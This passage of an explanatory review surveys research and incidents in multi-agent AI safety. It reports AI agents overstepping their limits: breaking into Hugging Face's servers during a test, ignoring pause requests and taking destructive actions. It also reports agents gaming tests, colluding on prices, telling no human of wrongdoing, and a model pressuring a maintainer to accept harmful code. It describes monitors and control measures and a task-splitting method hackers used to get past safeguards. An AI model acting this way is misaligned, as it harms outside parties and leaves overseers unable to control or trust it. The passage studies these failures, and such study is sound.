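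Being identical then helped the agents, because both worked out the same division and each knew which part was its own. It also helps when agents have to choose the same thing. When they needed to reach for the same ball, identical agents succeeded every time.

### Agents that set prices

In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers who all paid the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

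Suppose four sellers buy a product for 10 and share 100 customers, who always choose the lowest price. If all four charge 15, each sells to 25 customers and earns 125. A seller who drops its price to 14 gets all 100 customers and earns 400. Its rivals then have to cut their prices, and competition pushes the price towards 10. An agreement not to go below 15 protects the sellers' profits at the customers' expense.

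Anthropic then removed the private channel, but the agents matched each other's prices exactly by watching a public list. Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, since fierce competition would also lead to a single, much lower price. A regulator would need to check how far prices stay above costs. Still, the result suggests that banning private messages is not enough, because the sellers can coordinate through public prices.

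Instructions that reward profit are partly to blame. But a model that fixes prices as soon as it can is also at fault, because people usually expect a seller to obey competition law without being told.

### A shared goal and worse conduct

In the price experiment, the agents served different sellers. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all worked for the same client, using twelve tasks that tempted them to put business results before ethics.

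In ten of the tasks, a simulated consulting firm advised a client. The situations resembled real cases in which American agencies had punished companies. For example, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits by 25%, and mentioned that it earned most from poor households and some minorities, who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees. In the other two tasks, a software team built a program. One program recommended news articles, and false articles attracted more readers. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

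With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from single agents that refused to write the proposal or proposed something entirely different, which usually earned them a nearly perfect ethics score. Without these refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

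Given the bank's request, a single agent refused to help exploit vulnerable borrowers and suggested clearer loans and financial education instead. A team recommended targeting areas where households earned less than $45,000 and encouraging borrowers to keep refinancing. Because some members had raised ethical concerns, the team also recommended preparing documents to defend these practices to regulators. The single agent scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business, while the team scored 2.5 and 5.5.

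### How good intentions get lost

Shen and colleagues trace the problem largely to how teams divide their work. An agent assigned to search the web or project the bank's income saw only that small task and usually did it without considering ethics. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but their teammates ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Others, trying to be helpful, added warnings to bad proposals they could have rejected. A single agent sees the whole request and cannot leave the ethical question to another agent.

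Sometimes the team did not notice what it was doing. In one news project, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program should reduce misinformation, but another agent wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misleading they seemed. This was miscoordination in Hammond and colleagues' terms. With this code, 88% of the top fifty articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent.

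The software teams required agents to approve each other's work, which should have caught such mistakes, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. In another news project, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

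Shen and colleagues suspect that a reviewer can even make matters worse, because each agent may assume that ethics is someone else's responsibility. They base this on reading transcripts, which show that review failed but not how much a stricter reviewer would help. They suggest that future tests try having one agent monitor the others, or setting rules that bind the whole team.

Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consulting firm, with 3 to 16 agents and with or without a hierarchy, and the structure had only small effects. The agents' instructions about ethics mattered more. Adding a few agents told to ignore ethics made the proposals less ethical without a matching improvement in business results.

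### Can the scores be trusted?

AI models graded the consulting proposals, which is a possible weakness. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores of seven models from different companies to limit the effect of any model favouring its own work. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents 0.72 for ethics and the teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the AI graders' 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so the study could not measure how much people would disagree.

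The graders' instructions for the business scores also favoured proposals that addressed the client's actual request over those that replaced it with a more ethical one. An agent that turned down an unethical request therefore lost business points by design, which accounts for part of the apparent trade-off between ethics and effectiveness. The two software tasks avoid this problem because they measured readers, false articles, costs and missed cases directly.

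### Other models

The gap between teams and single agents depends heavily on the model. This table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Treating sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in consulting and in treating sepsis. When recommending news, both single agents and teams behaved better than before, but the gap between them stayed the same. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers need to test teams directly, because good behaviour by one agent does not reliably carry over to a team.

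Shen and colleagues also found large gaps between teams and single agents for Claude Sonnet 4, but not for the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-Mini was often bad at teamwork because its agents failed to send emails in the right format. The ethics scale came from the principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude, so the researchers also graded the OpenAI models by OpenAI's own published principles. Again, teams differed from single agents in only some of the tasks.

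This experiment is the strongest evidence here that using several agents can itself cause bad behavior, since a single agent running the same model behaved better when given the same request. But the results for Opus 4.5 show that dividing the work doesn't always have this effect. A team probably needs members that keep the purpose of the whole project in mind, and a manager that passes on the ethical limits with each small task.

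### Refusing without reporting

An agent can refuse to take part in something harmful and still fail to warn anyone. Zarov and colleagues tested this at several stages while training their model Avalon-M1 to work in organisations. In one scenario the agents could take control from humans, in another they could join a cyberattack, and in a third a company wanted engineers to sign a falsified safety report. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at every stage at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign.

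Reporting to people outside the team, by contrast, declined during training in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, and the decline lasted. In the scenario with the safety report, it fell partway through training and then recovered. A company that looked only at refusals would have concluded that training had not affected safety.

Zarov and colleagues think this may be because training rewarded the agents for results but never for reporting a problem. They have not tested this, but plan to reward reports in future work. If they are right, the rewards are more to blame than the number of agents, and a single agent trained in the same way might become less forthcoming too. But silence matters more in a team, because if one agent refuses to help with an attack and tells nobody, another may still carry it out.

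### Reputation and punishment in larger groups

Human groups often rely on reputation and punishment to discourage bad behaviour. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested whether these methods still work among AI agents as a group grows. In their game, an agent decides whether to give part of its money to a partner. When their main model was given a report that its current partner had kept everything in the past, it stopped giving. The same report about somebody else had no detectable effect.

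The remedy therefore depends on whether agents hear about the partners they deal with. In a simulation with simple programmed agents, every victim told four others what had happened. When Wu and Xiao made the group a hundred times larger, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard about its partner fell from 75% to 1.3%. When they replaced gossip with a public record, the share stayed near 93%. The agents were just as willing to punish in both cases, but in the larger group, agents relying on gossip rarely knew whom to punish.

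They also found that gossip fails above a critical group size, which is proportional to the number of agents who hear each report multiplied by how long they remember it. Gossip therefore works up to about the same group size whether four agents hear each report and remember it for ten rounds or eight agents hear it and remember it for five.

The same thing happened with language models. Gossip about one selfish member led to ten punishments in a group of eight, but did not affect any of 945 decisions in a group of 64. A test with a few agents may therefore make a remedy look much more reliable than it will be with thousands.

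A public record helps only if its reports are true or the agents can recognise false ones. Anthropic tested this ability by having an agent choose between routes with the help of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. If agents believe whatever they read, a public record will spread a false accusation to all of them.

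## Large AI teams at work: results and incidents

In experiments, researchers usually decide in advance how many agents take part, what they can access and when they stop. AI companies also put hundreds or thousands of agents to work on unsolved problems, without a comparison group. Some of these teams have made discoveries. Agents have also formed teams that nobody planned, and one such team broke into another company's computers.

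### Ten thousand agents and a mathematical proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute included the question among seven problems, offering $1 million for each.

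OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, confirmed the result.

OpenAI began on 1 September with all the open Millennium Prize problems and several easier ones. It divided its agents into groups and let them send messages only within their own group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others tried to disprove it, so a wrong guess could not mislead everyone.

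Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

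This arrangement had some of the advantages of both kinds of community in Zollman's models. The separate groups kept working on several approaches, and the researchers shared the results after each approach had time to develop. But people decided when to share results and where to send more agents, so the agents did not organise the whole effort themselves.

The agents also built on human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one with a singularity. Their method needed a force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem, and the agents seem to have supplied the missing step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute between OpenAI and the mathematician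 Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's tools for related unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and he asked whether OpenAI had benefited from it. OpenAI denies having seen the work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### Did it take a team?

OpenAI has not reported any attempt by a single agent with the same resources, so the proof shows what a large team can do, but not whether a single agent could have done the same.

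The clearest reason to use so many agents is to save time. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of work for one agent. But 10,000 agents that never exchanged a message could have done the same amount of work in the same time. OpenAI would have had to run such a group to find out whether communication helped. It would also have had to try 1,000 agents to find out whether it needed 10,000.

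The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Unless the messages were extremely long, the agents used far more tokens for their own reasoning than for talking to each other. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. The model the agents used was not for sale, and OpenAI puts the cost at several million dollars.

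With the help of several AI models, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof of a different result about the Euler equations by 22 August, after almost a year of work. The comparison is rough because they had weaker models than OpenAI's agents and were not solving the same problem. Still, their proof shows that two people with AI tools could make major progress in the same field.

### A team that nobody planned

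In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of them found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

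OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the AI-testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model.

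Most of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. So the agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out the answers the test expected. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym, which made them think the scoring program would check their records and reject any answer they got by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how to fool this program.

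OpenAI's version of the program never checked the records. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist because they had all relied on the same misleading evidence. They did better when they could check a claim themselves. Some agents blamed memory errors for unexplained restarts of their machines, but the group dropped the theory after others reported restarts without memory problems.

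### What the agents gained by sharing

The agents shared questions, discoveries, files and stolen login details, and passed on unfinished work. The agent that started the main message board was running out of its computing budget when it met another agent with the same task and much more of its budget left. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second became a coordinator that gave hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

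Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. OpenAI concludes that sharing made the agents much more capable. Both conclusions are judgements based on records, since nobody gave one agent the group's combined budget.

One part of the argument does not depend on such a comparison. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances or shut them down, so that others could learn from the results. A single agent cannot learn from an experiment that ends its own run. Several agents agreed to run these experiments only under pressure, and some reasoned that they had already spoiled their own task and had little to lose.

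The agents also had the usual coordination problems, even though most of them were copies of one model and had similar goals. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name and set off an action nobody wanted.

### Objections, but no reports

Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Another asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, a third agent objected, and the email was never sent. OpenAI also found agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

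Such objections rarely changed what the group did. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in, although many had recognised that it was outside their task. In one case, an agent stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and resumed.

No agent told a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised problems on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Zarov and colleagues found the same gap between refusing and reporting in their tests.

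Working in a group may have made the agents behave worse, since some justified the attack by saying that their peers were doing it. But most of the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so they were not typical. OpenAI thinks that the secret communication grew out of training in which agents had learned to work together, and that training had also rewarded some kinds of cheating.

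OpenAI had not switched on its usual monitoring for these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In another test, the model broke into infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Safeguards for individual agents might therefore have prevented much of the harm, although OpenAI has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

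The outside investigation has limits too. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though it did not pay the investigators. They had only six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some entries, apparently as small tests.

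### Two other incidents

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson compares the Hugging Face attack with two other cases. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code during a cybersecurity test. Copies of the model in different test runs had also coordinated through public code-sharing websites.

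In the other, older case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for a spying campaign. The hackers had divided the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and had separate agents carry them out, so that no single agent would notice the purpose of the whole. Something similar happened by accident in the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied. The hackers organised the Claude agents, which did not form a team against their operators' wishes.

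Anderson concludes that a group can be dangerous even if each member passes its safety checks, and that copies of a model may start misbehaving together when they face the same situation. A monitor built from the same model might misbehave too, so Anderson recommends building it from a different model, preferably one from another family. This would help only partly, since models from different companies make many of the same errors.

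Anderson also expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a larger goal has more reason to recruit others. The Hugging Face incident offers mixed support for this. The agents recruited others when stuck, but their only goal was to pass a test.

Training agents to resist others may make them ruthless, just as training them to defer to teammates may lead them to join in an attack. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, the model lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated vending business. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. When it left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

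### Which cases become public

A single case can prove that something is possible, and detailed records can help explain how it happened, but neither shows how often it happens. Suppose companies run 1,000 large teams in a year, and ten make famous discoveries while ten others cause serious breaches. If the public hears only about those twenty, large teams will seem to make famous discoveries half the time and cause serious breaches the other half, although each outcome occurred in only 1% of teams.

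Companies have good reason to announce discoveries. OpenAI tried many problems and moved its agents to the one that looked most promising, so its success there is weak evidence of how such a team would do on a typical open problem.

Incidents are more likely to become public if they harm outsiders. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the company did not publicly disclose its role in the Hugging Face attack until 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported a break-in. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have heard about them.

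Public lists of incidents can have this bias too. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, bases its classification on a press article. A more representative record would need to include failures that harmed nobody and the number of teams that ran without trouble.

### Safeguards between different owners

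OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Hugging Face could only lock them out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, distinguish three situations according to who governs the agents:

| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
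| One organisation | An insurer's agents process claims | The insurer |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | Companies' agents trade in a shared marketplace | Each company for its own agents, and all of them through the rules |
| No common authority | Agents meet on the open internet | Each owner for its own agents; the rest requires public infrastructure or collective action |

Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can, but they do not recommend policies. The gaps they point to include standards for identifying agents and methods for testing several agents together.

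Identity matters because a company under attack needs to know whom to call. The agents on OpenAI's message board also had trouble identifying each other, and after the case of mistaken identity, at least 19 of them began to publish digital signatures to prove who had written a message. But at least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. Even a genuine signature proves only who sent an order. The agent that accepted a go-ahead from a peer also needed to know whether that peer had the right to give it.

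Once a victim can trace an agent to its owner, a court can make the owner pay. Suppose monitoring costs a company $1 million a year and prevents a 5% chance of a breach that would cost others $50 million. The monitoring is worth having because it prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million, but unless the company is liable for the damage, it saves money by not monitoring. Liability is harder to assign when agents from several owners each contribute a harmless-looking step, so companies that share a marketplace would do well to agree in advance on who pays.

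Owners can also limit which agents and services their agents can reach. Reid and colleagues consider tightly restricting an agent's scope as one option for the open internet. The Hugging Face incident shows that such limits have to cover shared services as well as direct messages, because OpenAI had not given these agents any means of talking to each other. However, agents cannot pool what their owners know if they cannot communicate.

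Joint testing could reveal problems that appear only when agents interact. According to Anderson, the safety documents that companies publish with new models contain hardly any such tests. Testing every combination would be expensive, since twenty companies with one agent each make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and any update could change the results. A test with a few agents may also miss failures that occur only among thousands of agents, as Wu and Xiao found with gossip. A marketplace could at least test each new agent with a sample of its existing agents before admitting it, but nobody controls which agents enter the open internet.
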